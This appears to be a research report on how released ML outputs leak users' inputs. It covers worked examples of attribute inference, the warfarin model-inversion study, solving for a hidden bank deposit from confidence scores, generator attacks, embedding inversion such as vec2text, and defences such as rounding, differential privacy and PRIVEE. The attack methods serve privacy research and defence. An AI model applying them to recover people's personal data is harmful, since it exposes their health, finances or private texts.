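# Privacy of User Inputs When a Model's Outputs Are Released

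## How a model's output reveals something about its input

In each query, a trained machine-learning model receives data about a person, called the input, and computes an answer, such as a diagnosis, a match between two faces, a paragraph of text or a film recommendation. The released output is whatever part of that answer reaches someone other than the person it concerns. Because the answer depends on the input, anyone who sees the released output can learn something about the input, and the privacy question is how much they can learn.

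*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A health-management service on a phone recommends insulin based on a user's record. A third party sees the recommendation on a shared screen or in a telemetry log (the usage data that an app sends back to its maker). This onlooker never sees the record but knows the user's approximate age, sex and height from a public profile, and lacks only the body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. If the recommendation depends strongly on body mass index among people of that age, sex and height, only some values could have produced it. The onlooker can find them by submitting made-up records to the same service, with the same age, sex and height but different body mass indexes, and noting where the answer switches to "insulin recommended". This rules out every value on the other side of the switch,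 so the onlooker can narrow down the user's body mass index even though neither the user nor the service disclosed it.

No design removes this leak entirely, because a prediction has to depend on the input to be useful, as Jin and colleagues point out. If the service gave the same answer at every body mass index, the onlooker would learn nothing about the patient's index, but the patient would get advice that ignored it. A designer can change how finely the answer separates one input from another. For example, an answer shared by everyone with a body mass index between 30 and 40 is still medical advice, and it leaves the onlooker with a wide range. Such methods can't hide the answer itself, so someone who reads "insulin recommended" learns something about the user's health without doing any calculation.

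### Who sees what, from collection to release

Different people see the data at each step of a model's life. A hospital, insurer or app company that collects people's records normally sees them in full, unless each person's device adds noise to the record before sending it, as in local differential privacy. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) calls the theft or accidental release of such records direct exposure, as opposed to indirect exposure, in which the attacker only infers the data.

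A developer, who sees the records, then trains the model on them. Customers who later use the model do not see the records, but the model's parameters can retain traces of individual records.

A person who sends a query to a trained model may not appear anywhere in its training data. When the model runs in the cloud, users usually send their prompts word for word to the provider's servers, where the provider may log them, according to *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), a paper on private use of language models. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report in *Position* that in September 2025 Anthropic lengthened its retention of consumer chats from 30 days to five years for users who do not opt out of training, and that OpenAI kept even "temporary" chats for up to 30 days. They also cite more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, that became public through shared links, so readers could see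 the users' inputs without having to infer them.

The insulin patient loses some privacy at release, when a third party sees the output but not the input. Jin and colleagues list several ways this can happen: a person standing nearby, a shared screen or screenshot, a telemetry log, or a later action that reveals the answer, such as a company offering a service to one customer and withholding it from another. Encrypting the connection or using an honest provider does not prevent this, because the attacker reads an answer that the provider computed correctly and delivered as intended.

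Computer scientists use "inference" for the stage at which a trained model answers queries, which is a different sense of the word from an attacker's guesswork. In 2020 Mireshghallah and colleagues found only a handful of methods for protecting inputs at this stage, compared with a large literature on privacy during data collection and training. The imbalance has lasted. Mireshghallah and Li surveyed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either models memorising training data or cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining categories, which include the inference of personal attributes from innocuous-looking data, made up less than 8%. Those categories do not exactly match leakage through released outputs, so the figure shows where research effort has gone but is not a precise count of work on this problem.

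### What the attacker holds

An attacker's chances of inferring the input depend on how detailed the output is. Some classifiers return only a hard label, the single class they choose, such as "insulin recommended" or "spam". Many services also return confidence scores, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each possible class. Some return an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text for search and matching, and a language model may return its probability for every possible next word along with the text. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ranks the hard label as the least informative of the outputs it compares. In the insulin example, the recommendation alone is consistent with a range of body mass indices. If the service also displayed a score of 0.71, and the score rose steadily with body mass index, the attacker could search for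 the one value that yields 0.71.

The attacker's access to the model also matters, because the attacker has to know which inputs lead to which outputs. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual range of access. An attacker with black-box access can submit queries and read the replies. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when the attacker knows the model's architecture or which public model the developer adapted. An attacker's level of access can change. A company that installs a model on its customers' phones gives white-box access to any customer who can extract it, and an attacker who copies a model through repeated queries can then study the copy. A limit on the number of queries slows the search through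 candidate inputs.

The attacker also brings side information, meaning whatever they know about the person or the population before seeing the output. Side information can identify people even when no model is involved. Mireshghallah and colleagues recount that Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified subscribers by comparing the ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. In studies of attacks on models, researchers commonly assume that the attacker knows every attribute of the person except the one under attack, and Jin and colleagues do the same. An attacker who knows the patient's age only to within ten years, and nothing about her blood tests, is left with a wider range of possible body mass indexes, because any value that fits a plausible combination of the unknown facts remains possible.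 Results obtained under the full assumption therefore describe a well-informed attacker, such as a relative or an insurer, better than a stranger.

### Four threats and one overworked name

Input reconstruction recovers all or most of an input from the released output, for example, a photograph from its embedding or a prompt from the model's reply. *Inference Privacy* (Tian and Tandon, 2024) argues for a privacy guarantee at the inference stage because of this risk. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of the input and works out one unknown fact in it, as the onlooker does with the body mass index.

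Membership inference threatens the privacy of people whose records were used to train a model, even if they never used the model themselves. The attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Salem and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. An attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training set also learns that the person was infected.

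Model inversion, in its narrower sense, reconstructs typical examples of a model's training data. The attacker starts with a synthetic input and repeatedly alters it to raise the model's confidence that it belongs to a chosen class. In a face-recognition system, each class is one person, so the result is a likeness of that person. In an experiment that Mireshghallah and colleagues reproduce, the attacker had only a name and the system's confidence scores. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the reconstructed images resemble the training data in content but are not actual training records.

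If an insulin patient's record was never in the training set, membership inference poses no risk to her, but attribute inference does whenever someone sees an answer about her. Much of the literature obscures this, partly because it defines attribute inference as an attack on training records, and partly because it uses "model inversion" for several different attacks. *Input Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for inferring users' inputs from outputs. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) applies it to attribute inference in which the attacker knows the whole record except the sensitive attribute. Zhou and colleagues use it for recovering training data or private characteristics that the model represents. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) divides it into attribute inference and "typical instance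 reconstruction", while a review, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses it for reconstructing data used either to train a model or to query it. Salem and colleagues note that attribute inference was first formalised, "confusingly", under the name model inversion. A claim that a defence "stops model inversion" is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows whose data the attacker was after. Jin and colleagues use the term only for reconstructing typical training examples and keep separate names for the other threats.

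### Measuring what the output adds

An attacker can guess a secret correctly without learning anything from the output. *Self-Defense* (2024), a paper on information leakage, gives the example of an attacker who guesses a password, either because the user chose a weak one or because the system leaked information about it. Only the leak is the system's fault. A natural measure of leakage is therefore the attacker's chance of success with the output minus the chance without it. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines this exactly for an attacker who gets one guess. Before seeing an output, the attacker's best guess is the most probable secret. Afterward, it is the most probable secret given that output. The additive leakage is the second chance of success, averaged over all outputs, minus the first.

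Suppose the onlooker in the insulin case has narrowed the person's body mass index to five equally likely bands, so a guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose also that, for a person of this age, sex and height, the service recommends insulin only in the top two bands.

| What the onlooker sees | How often | Bands left | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5 | 20% |
| "Insulin recommended" | 40% | 2 | 50% |
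| "Insulin not recommended" | 60% | 3 | 33.3% |
| Either answer, on average | 100% | – | 40% |

The service leaks 20 percentage points on average, but 30 points about the patients to whom it recommends insulin. An average can hide people who are much more exposed. Salem and colleagues warn of the same effect in membership inference, where an attack that does no better than chance across a population may still work well on particular individuals. If the service released a different score for each band, the onlooker would always be right and the leakage would be 80 points.

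Salem and colleagues also describe a rescaled version, called advantage, defined as (success − G)/(1 − G), where G is the success rate of guessing alone. It is 0 for an attacker who gains nothing and 1 for one who is always right. The average in the table corresponds to (0.4 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.25. Other researchers divide the two success rates instead of subtracting them. The difference matters for rare secrets. An output that raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but makes a correct guess a thousand times more likely.

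A harmless model can look dangerous if an attack's accuracy isn't compared with what an attacker could guess without the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared four published black-box attacks with imputation, a standard statistical method that fills in a missing value from the other known values, without access to the model. On census and Texas hospital data, imputation was more accurate than three of the attacks and about as accurate as the fourth. Judged by accuracy on those data, the attacks' apparent success came from correlations in the population, which attackers could have exploited without the model.

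Researchers disagree about which baseline to subtract. Yeom and colleagues were concerned with training data, so their main definition subtracts the attacker's success against people outside the training set from the success against people in it. They argue that if a model has merely learned a general pattern, an inference that follows from the pattern should not be attributed to the model. By this definition the insulin patient loses no privacy, because what the attacker learns about people who, like her, are outside the training set is part of the baseline. Salem and colleagues likewise call it debatable whether information about people outside the training set counts as a privacy risk. This doubt matters little for someone who has just submitted her own record, since the model computed the output from it. For released outputs, the appropriate baseline is the success of an attacker who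 has the same side information and the same access to the model but has not seen her output.

### Differential privacy

Every figure in the table depends on five equally likely bands and one particular onlooker, but a designer cannot foresee what every future attacker will know. Differential privacy avoids this problem by placing a condition only on the system. The system must add enough randomness that any result is almost as likely after a specified change in the data as before. Someone who sees the result then has little basis for telling which version of the data produced it.

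Formally, let M be the randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be any two versions of the data that differ in the specified way. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition also holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε, known as the privacy budget, limits how far the probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Apart from δ, the probabilities must be equal at ε = 0, while one may exceed the other by about 10% at ε = 0.1 and may be 2.7 times as large at ε = 1. δ is a small extra allowance, which NIST interprets as the probability that information leaks beyond what ε permits. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

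Suppose the insulin service gives its true answer three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise, and the specified change is any change in body mass index. Either answer is then at most three times as likely under one value as under another (0.75 against 0.25), so the condition holds with e^ε = 3, or ε of about 1.1. With the same five bands, the onlooker's average success falls from 40% to 30%, which halves the leakage. However, one patient in four gets a wrong recommendation, which no health service could accept.

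The guarantee also limits an attacker who only wants to tell two versions of the data apart. Such an attacker can raise a false alarm or miss a detection, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses the definition as a limit on both errors at once. The false-alarm rate plus e^ε times the missed-detection rate must be at least 1 − δ, and the same must hold with the two rates swapped. For an onlooker who takes the noisy insulin answer at face value, both rates are 0.25, so the sum is 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1, the lowest the guarantee allows.

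The formal guarantee becomes very weak at large values of ε. Yeom and colleagues proved that a pure guarantee limits an attacker's advantage in membership inference to at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1, but above ε = 0.69 it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. NIST reports that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, at which e^ε is more than 300 million. Large values are common in practice because small ones reduce accuracy. The analysis assumes the worst case, so the real leakage may be far lower than the bound. NIST therefore recommends testing such systems with actual attacks in addition to analyzing them theoretically.

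What the guarantee protects depends on which change it covers. In machine learning, D and D′ are usually two training sets that differ in one person's record, and the developer adds the noise during training. The finished model can then answer each query exactly. Jin and colleagues observe that this limits what the model retains about any training record but places no direct limit on what an answer reveals about the input that prompted it. A hospital could train the insulin model under a strict privacy budget, and the onlooker could still work out a range for the patient's body mass index from the recommendation.

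## Working out personal data from a prediction

A model computes its output from the input by a fixed calculation, so an attacker who knows the calculation, the output and part of the input can sometimes work out the rest. In the insulin case, the onlooker found a range of possible body mass indexes by trial and error. More detailed outputs allow more exact methods. For example, a bank can use three confidence scores to calculate how much money a customer keeps at another company, to within a fraction of a percent.

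### The warfarin study

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014) and named it "model inversion". They studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose a patient needs, so researchers have built models that predict it from the patient's genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines.

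The attacker in the study knows a patient's dose and some background facts, can query the model, and wants to find out which version of a gene the patient has. The attacker lists every possible record that fits the known facts and runs each one through the model. A record gets more weight if the dose the model predicts for it is close to the patient's real dose, and if its values are common in the population. The attacker then adds up the weights for each version of the gene and picks the version with the highest total.

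Doctors settle on the real dose after weeks of blood tests. It can differ from the model's prediction, so the attacker has to allow for the model's errors. Someone who saw the prediction itself would have an easier task, because they could discard every record that did not produce exactly that dose.

The researchers trained the model on 2,644 patients. Guessing the most common version of VKORC1 for every patient would be right for 36% of them, and the attack was right for up to 58%. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common version, which was right about 75% of the time. A model built specifically to predict CYP2C9 did no better.

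Fredrikson and colleagues also trained dosing models with differential privacy. At ε = 1, the attack beat the 36% baseline by only five percentage points. But in simulated clinical trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed starting dose that doctors normally use.

### Solving for a bank deposit

The warfarin attacker has to weigh up probabilities, but Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* that an attacker with confidence scores can sometimes calculate the unknown facts directly. In their example, a bank knows a credit card applicant's age and income, and a financial technology company knows the applicant's deposit and how often they shop online. The two firms train a joint model without showing each other their data, an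 arrangement called vertical federated learning. For each new applicant, the bank receives confidence scores, which the model computes from all four facts. The bank also has the model's weights, which it uses to check and explain decisions.

The attack works even if the firms encrypt the whole calculation, because it needs only the final scores. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that attackers can reconstruct inputs from prediction scores even under the strongest cryptographic protection it describes.

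The model in the example is a logistic regression. For each class k, it multiplies every fact by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, z_k. It then converts the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1:

v_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_c)),

where c is the number of classes. The bank can't recover the raw scores themselves, because adding the same number to all of them would leave the confidence scores unchanged. But the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when the bank subtracts the logarithm of one confidence score from the logarithm of the next:

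ln v_k − ln v_(k+1) = z_k − z_(k+1).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the applicant's facts. The bank knows the weights and some of the facts, so each pair of neighbouring classes gives it a linear equation in the unknown facts. With c classes it has c − 1 equations, which are generally enough to find up to c − 1 unknowns exactly, but not if one equation repeats information from the others. A model with two classes gives one equation, so the bank can solve for one unknown.

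Luo and colleagues work through a case with three classes and these weights:

| | Age | Income | Deposit | Shopping count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| Class 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Class 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. The bank receives the scores 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049, so the two differences between logarithms are 2.334 and 0.539. For the first equation, the bank subtracts the weights for class 2 from those for class 1. Age and income then contribute 25 × 0.02 − 2,000 × 0.0003 = −0.1. For the second, it subtracts the weights for class 3 from those for class 2, and age and income contribute 25 × 0.05 + 2,000 × 0.0004 = 2.05. Moving these known amounts to the other side leaves two equations:

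0.0003 × deposit + 0.01 × shopping count = 2.434

−0.0002 × deposit + 0.03 × shopping count = −1.511

The solution is a deposit of 8,011.8 and a shopping count of 3.046. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the errors come from rounding to three decimals.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets covering bank marketing, credit cards, drive diagnosis and the popularity of news articles. Each had between 30,000 and 58,509 records and between 20 and 59 features (the facts in each record). The attack recovered the unknown features without error whenever there were at least as many equations as unknown features. For example, the drive diagnosis data have 11 classes, which give ten equations, so an attacker could recover up to ten unknown features of every record.

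When there are more unknowns than equations, infinitely many solutions fit, and the attack picks the one whose values are smallest overall. This works well when the true values are small. The error grew with the number of unknowns, and fastest on the bank marketing data, where the true values are larger. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, improved the estimates by using the known range of each feature. The smallest solution can fall outside that range, for example by giving a negative deposit. Their attacks use a point near the centre of the solutions within the known ranges, which limits how wrong the estimate can be.

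Rassouli and colleagues also found that the bank doesn't always need to know the other company's weights. Suppose the company contributes only one feature, and the bank knows whether the numbers in the equation are positive or negative. The bank collects many predictions and assumes that the most extreme ones belong to customers at the two ends of the feature's range. It can then place everyone else in between, and its average error shrinks towards zero as it collects more predictions.

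### What rounding hides

An obvious defence is to release the scores with fewer decimal places. The figures in the next three paragraphs show how this affects the bank example. They were calculated for this report from the weights in the table and are not results from Luo and colleagues.

With two decimals, the bank sees 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05. Solving the same equations gives a deposit of about 8,218 and a shopping count of about 2.1. The bank can allow for rounding, since a score shown as 0.08 could be anything from 0.075 to 0.085. The deposit then lies between about 7,900 and 8,500, and the shopping count between 0 and about 5.5. Rounding hides the customer's shopping habits fairly well but hardly protects the deposit, because the deposit contributes 2.4 to the first equation and the shopping count only 0.03. A small error in the scores can therefore be larger than the shopping count's contribution.

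If the scores are rounded to one decimal place, the bank sees 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0. Zero has no logarithm, so the bank loses one of its equations. The other equation still restricts the deposit. The first score must be between 0.85 and 0.95 and the second between 0.05 and 0.15, so if the shopping count is between 0 and 10, the deposit is between about 5,800 and 10,100. A more careful attacker would also use the fact that the third score is below 0.05 and the three scores add up to 1, which narrows the range to about 6,840 to 9,980.

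Luo and colleagues found in experiments that rounding scores to three decimals made little difference, while rounding to one decimal made the equation-solving attack less accurate than random guessing. But that attack treats rounded scores as exact. The bank example suggests that an attacker who treats them as ranges can still learn a lot.

### Decision trees and single labels

Some models, such as decision trees, release no useful scores. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the applicant is over 30, and each result leads to another test or to a final label. Luo and colleagues showed that a bank with a copy of the tree can learn hidden facts from the label alone.

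The bank follows the tree from the top, taking the correct branch at questions about age or income, which it already knows, and keeping both branches at questions about the deposit. It then discards every path that ends in a different label from the model's. In the researchers' example, the tree has five paths. The applicant's age and income leave two, and only one of those ends in the right label. That path requires a deposit above 5,000, so the bank learns that the applicant's deposit is above that amount. An attacker without the tree can find a similar range by sending made-up records to the model and watching where the label changes, as in the insulin case.

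If several paths remain, the attacker picks one at random. Luo and colleagues therefore measured how often the attack put hidden features on the correct side of the tree's thresholds. It generally did better than choosing a path at random, and its advantage shrank as the number of hidden features grew. The drive diagnosis data were an exception because they have 11 possible labels, so few paths lead to any one label and knowing the label rules out most of the tree.

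This method fails on a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. If 40 trees out of 100 vote for a class, there are more than 10^28 possible sets of 40 trees, far too many for the attacker to check.

### Learning from many predictions

These methods are also hard to apply to neural networks, because their calculations are too complicated to turn into a few simple equations. For neural networks and random forests, Luo and colleagues designed an attack that uses predictions about many people, which a bank could collect over a week or a month of normal business.

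The bank trains a second neural network, the generator, to estimate the hidden features. Suppose an applicant is 25 with an income of 2,000, and the joint model gave a score of 0.7. The generator takes the age and income, along with some random numbers, and outputs an estimated deposit of 2,000 and shopping count of 2. The bank puts these estimates and the known facts through the joint model, which returns 0.5. The bank then uses the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 to adjust the generator. After many rounds with many applicants, the generator's estimates produce scores close to the real ones. The bank doesn't need to see any true deposits during this training.

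A single score would fit many combinations of deposit and shopping count. The generator has to find a pattern linking the known features to the hidden ones that fits all the scores, so it works best when the two sets of features are strongly related. In the experiments, more predictions led to smaller errors. With a random forest, the bank can't calculate how to adjust the generator from the forest's votes, so it first trains a neural network to imitate the forest and then runs the attack on that network.

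The generator often beat random guessing, but its estimates could be rough. In one test on the bank marketing data, the model was a logistic regression and 40% of the features were hidden. With every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the generator's mean squared error (the average squared difference between guesses and true values) was 0.122, against 0.246 for random guessing. An error of 0.122 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35, or about a third of a feature's range. Attacks on neural networks were more accurate than attacks on logistic regressions and random forests. On random forests with 10% of features hidden, the generator put more than 80% of the hidden features on the correct side of the trees' thresholds in two of the datasets.

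### Defences against the generator

Rounding the scores had little effect on the generator, because even coarse scores preserve the overall pattern it learns. Luo and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it relies less on details of the training data. This increased the attacker's error only slightly. They suggested, but did not test, removing features that are closely related to the other company's data, hiding the model's weights from the bank, and simulating the attack on secure hardware before releasing each prediction. They rejected differential privacy because, in its usual form, it would require the model to give nearly the same answer for every possible input.

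In *PRIVEE*, Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) repeated the generator attack on five datasets. The table shows the attacker's mean squared error, at the middle of the three attack strengths they tried, for three of them: drive diagnosis, Adult Income (census records) and MNIST (images of handwritten digits).

| Defence | Drive diagnosis | Adult Income | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.232 | 0.103 |
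| Two decimals | 0.149 | 0.263 | 0.103 |
| One decimal | 0.143 | 0.229 | 0.106 |
| Differentially private noise, ε = 0.5 | 1.019 | 1.117 | 0.965 |
| PRIVEE-U | 16.074 | 6.548 | 20.491 |

Rounding again made little difference. Adding noise to the scores raised the error much more, but reduced the model's accuracy by 56 percentage points on drive diagnosis and 11 on Adult Income.

PRIVEE-U, the researchers' own defence, multiplies each score by a random factor. Higher scores get larger factors, so the order of the scores and the predicted class stay the same. The size of the attack's errors under this defence is a misleading measure of privacy. If the features run from 0 to 1, as in the earlier experiments, an attacker could guess 0.5 every time and never have an error above 0.25. An error of 16 therefore means that the altered scores made this particular attack inaccurate. It doesn't show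 how much someone could learn from them with a better method.

The bank example suggests that an attacker could learn quite a lot. This calculation is again our own, using settings from the PRIVEE tests. With three classes, the factor for the highest score is between 4.2 and 5.8, and the factor for the second highest is between 2.6 and 4.2. An attacker who knows these ranges can work out the original ratio of the two scores to within a factor of about 2.2. If the shopping count is between 0 and 10, the attacker can narrow the deposit to a range at most about 3,000 wide, which is similar to the result of rounding to one decimal.

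Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not provide differential privacy. The method also gets weaker if the attacker can query the same input repeatedly, because it draws new random factors each time and the attacker can compare the results. It also depends on a trusted coordinator, who sees the original scores and applies the factors.

### Could the attacker have guessed anyway?

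A correct inference is evidence that a model leaks personal data only if the attacker couldn't have guessed as well without the model. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone can do as well by always guessing "male".

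*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* raised this objection against a whole line of research. The most accurate of the four attacks it tested was only slightly better than filling in the missing facts from population data, which that attack also used. Always guessing the most common value did at least as well as the other three attacks in three out of four tests. The paper was about people in the training data, but it found the same risk for people outside it, so the objection also matters for someone who sends a new query.

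The same paper found that a model is more useful to attackers who know little about the population. In one test, attackers had to pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 records to learn from, an attacker picked correctly 62% of the time without the model and 64% of the time with full access to it. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%.

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, reply that averages hide the people most at risk. In their experiments, attacks worked best on groups in which the hidden fact was strongly related to the model's output. An attacker can look for these groups by changing the hidden fact in a query and seeing how much the confidence score changes. When the relationship was strong in the training data but weaker in the attacker's own data, attacks using the model beat guesses from population data.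 This advantage depends on the attacker having poor data about the group.

Researchers now check more often that they aren't counting ordinary statistical prediction as a privacy leak. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), does this by comparing its attack with guesses learned from a separate dataset.

The objection is serious for the warfarin results. The 36% baseline ignores everything the attacker knows about the patient, including race. According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, one variant of VKORC1 makes up about 13% of gene copies among African-Americans, 40% among white people and 92% among Asian people. If a person's two copies are independent, someone who knew only a patient's race could correctly guess the VKORC1 genotype of about 76%, 48% and 85% of people in these groups. Much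 of the attack's success may therefore have come from race rather than the dose.

Francis and Wagner go further and argue that the warfarin study reached the wrong conclusion. The attack was only 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so they put the real privacy loss at 3 points instead of 22. The 3-point figure is a reasonable measure of what patients lose by having their records in the training data, but it doesn't measure what a patient loses when someone learns their dose, because the attacker knew the doses of both groups. A fair test would compare an attacker who knows the patient's background and dose with one who knows only the background, and neither figure comes from that comparison.

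The objection does not apply to exact equations. Suppose a second bank customer has the same age, income and shopping count as the first, but a deposit of 3,000. The model would give this customer scores of 0.654, 0.285 and 0.061, and solving the bank's equations would give a deposit of about 3,000. Someone working only from age and income would guess the same deposit for both customers. The bank can tell them apart only because it has seen their scores. The objection also does not apply to a decision tree when only one path fits the label, because the deposit must then be above 5,000, however unusual that is for a 25-year-old.

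The generator attack falls between these cases, because it uses each person's scores but relies on patterns across many people. Luo and colleagues compared it only with random guesses, which are easy to beat. For instance, if a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.083, lower than the generator's 0.122 in the bank marketing test. The real features may not be spread evenly, so this doesn't show that the attack failed. To find out what the scores added, researchers would need to compare the generator's results with predictions of the hidden features based only on the known features and population data.

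## Rebuilding images and text from embeddings and scores

The bank could use three scores to solve for two unknown facts. An embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an attacker can try to recover the whole input, such as a sentence or an image of a face.

A clinic that wants to search its notes by meaning can run each note through an embedding model, which turns the text into a list of, say, 768 numbers, called an embedding. Notes with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a search program can find relevant notes by comparing the numbers. Many organisations rent this kind of search from an outside company. The customer sends the company only the embeddings and keeps the text, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Face recognition systems also store an embedding for each enrolled person and compare it with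 the embedding of whoever is in front of the camera. In both cases someone other than the person concerned holds the embedding, which makes it a released output even though nobody reads it as an answer.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) write in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that many developers assume embeddings are private because they keep a text's meaning but lose its wording. If this assumption is wrong, an organisation that deletes its texts and keeps only the embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds may still hold the texts in recoverable form.

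### Decoding and searching

An attacker can recover an input from its embedding by training a decoder. The attacker collects public texts or photographs, runs each one through the target's embedding model, and trains the decoder to turn the embeddings back into the inputs. The attacker then runs the decoder on a stolen embedding. Training can take days, but each reconstruction is quick.

Alternatively, the attacker can search for the input. They make a guess, compute its embedding, measure how close it is to the stolen one, and keep changes that bring it closer. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Searching needs no training but can take many queries for each input.

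A search also lets attackers check their guesses. Morris and colleagues point out that two different texts rarely have the same embedding, so an attacker whose guess reaches a similarity of exactly 1 can be sure that it is the original text. The warfarin attacker had no such confirmation. The check is less exact for faces. A recognition system is designed to give nearly the same embedding to different photographs of one person, so a close match confirms the face but not the particular photograph.

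Some face recognition systems report only how similar a submitted photograph is to the enrolled one, not the embedding. Attackers can use that score alone to search for the enrolled face by altering an image to raise the score, according to *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025).

### How vec2text works

Morris and colleagues combined the two methods in an attack called vec2text. A decoder writes a first guess at the text. A second model, the corrector, receives the stolen embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between the two, and the text of the guess, and writes a better guess. The attacker then repeats the correction with each new guess.

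One example is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but gave his birth date as 11 August 1974 and his birthplace as Erlangen. The second had the right year and both professions, but the wrong day and town. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The researchers trained vec2text on five million Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens (words or word pieces), using an open embedding model called GTR-base. Its first guess was never exactly right, but after 50 rounds of correction it had recovered 41% of passages exactly. This rose to 92% when the attacker kept several candidates in each round and continued with the closest ones. Longer passages were much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, the attack recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens exactly, but only 8%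 of passages averaging 81 tokens, although it still got most of the words in the longer passages.

Morris and colleagues also tested short extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. Vec2text recovered 26% of the extracts exactly and 89% of the full names. An attacker could almost never guess an invented name without the embedding, so the objection that the attacker could have guessed anyway hardly applies to these names.

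### Newer attacks on text

Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on GTR-base and two newer commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They assumed that the attacker has stolen an embedding, knows which model produced it, and can query that model. They tested the attack on 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows how many texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

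| Texts | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Snippets of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts such as questions about symptoms, not patient records, and their repetitive phrasing may have made them easier to recover. The attack used at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate at a time, so an attack with more rounds or candidates might do better. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well a decoder could guess the text without the embedding. This matters more for their partial-similarity scores than for exact matches, since a decoder is unlikely to guess a whole 60-character sentence by chance.

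Vec2text needs a new decoder for every embedding model and a query for every correction. Later attacks reduce one requirement or the other:

- The decoders in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) don't query the embedding model during the attack. Trained on two million texts per model, they reached accuracies of 75% to 81% on three recent open models, although these are not rates of exact recovery.
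- ALGEN (2025) trains a decoder for the attacker's own embedding model, using public text. It then learns a simple linear conversion from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's, which takes far less data than training a new decoder.
- Zero2Text, by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), requires no advance training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them against the stolen embedding, improving the conversion between the two embedding models along the way.

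An attacker who can't query the victim's model can train a substitute from leaked texts and their embeddings, as in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024). *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares these methods and finds that all need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked text-embedding pairs. Keeping the model private therefore makes an attack harder, but many organisations use the same few commercial models, which anyone can query for a small fee.

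### Faces and other images

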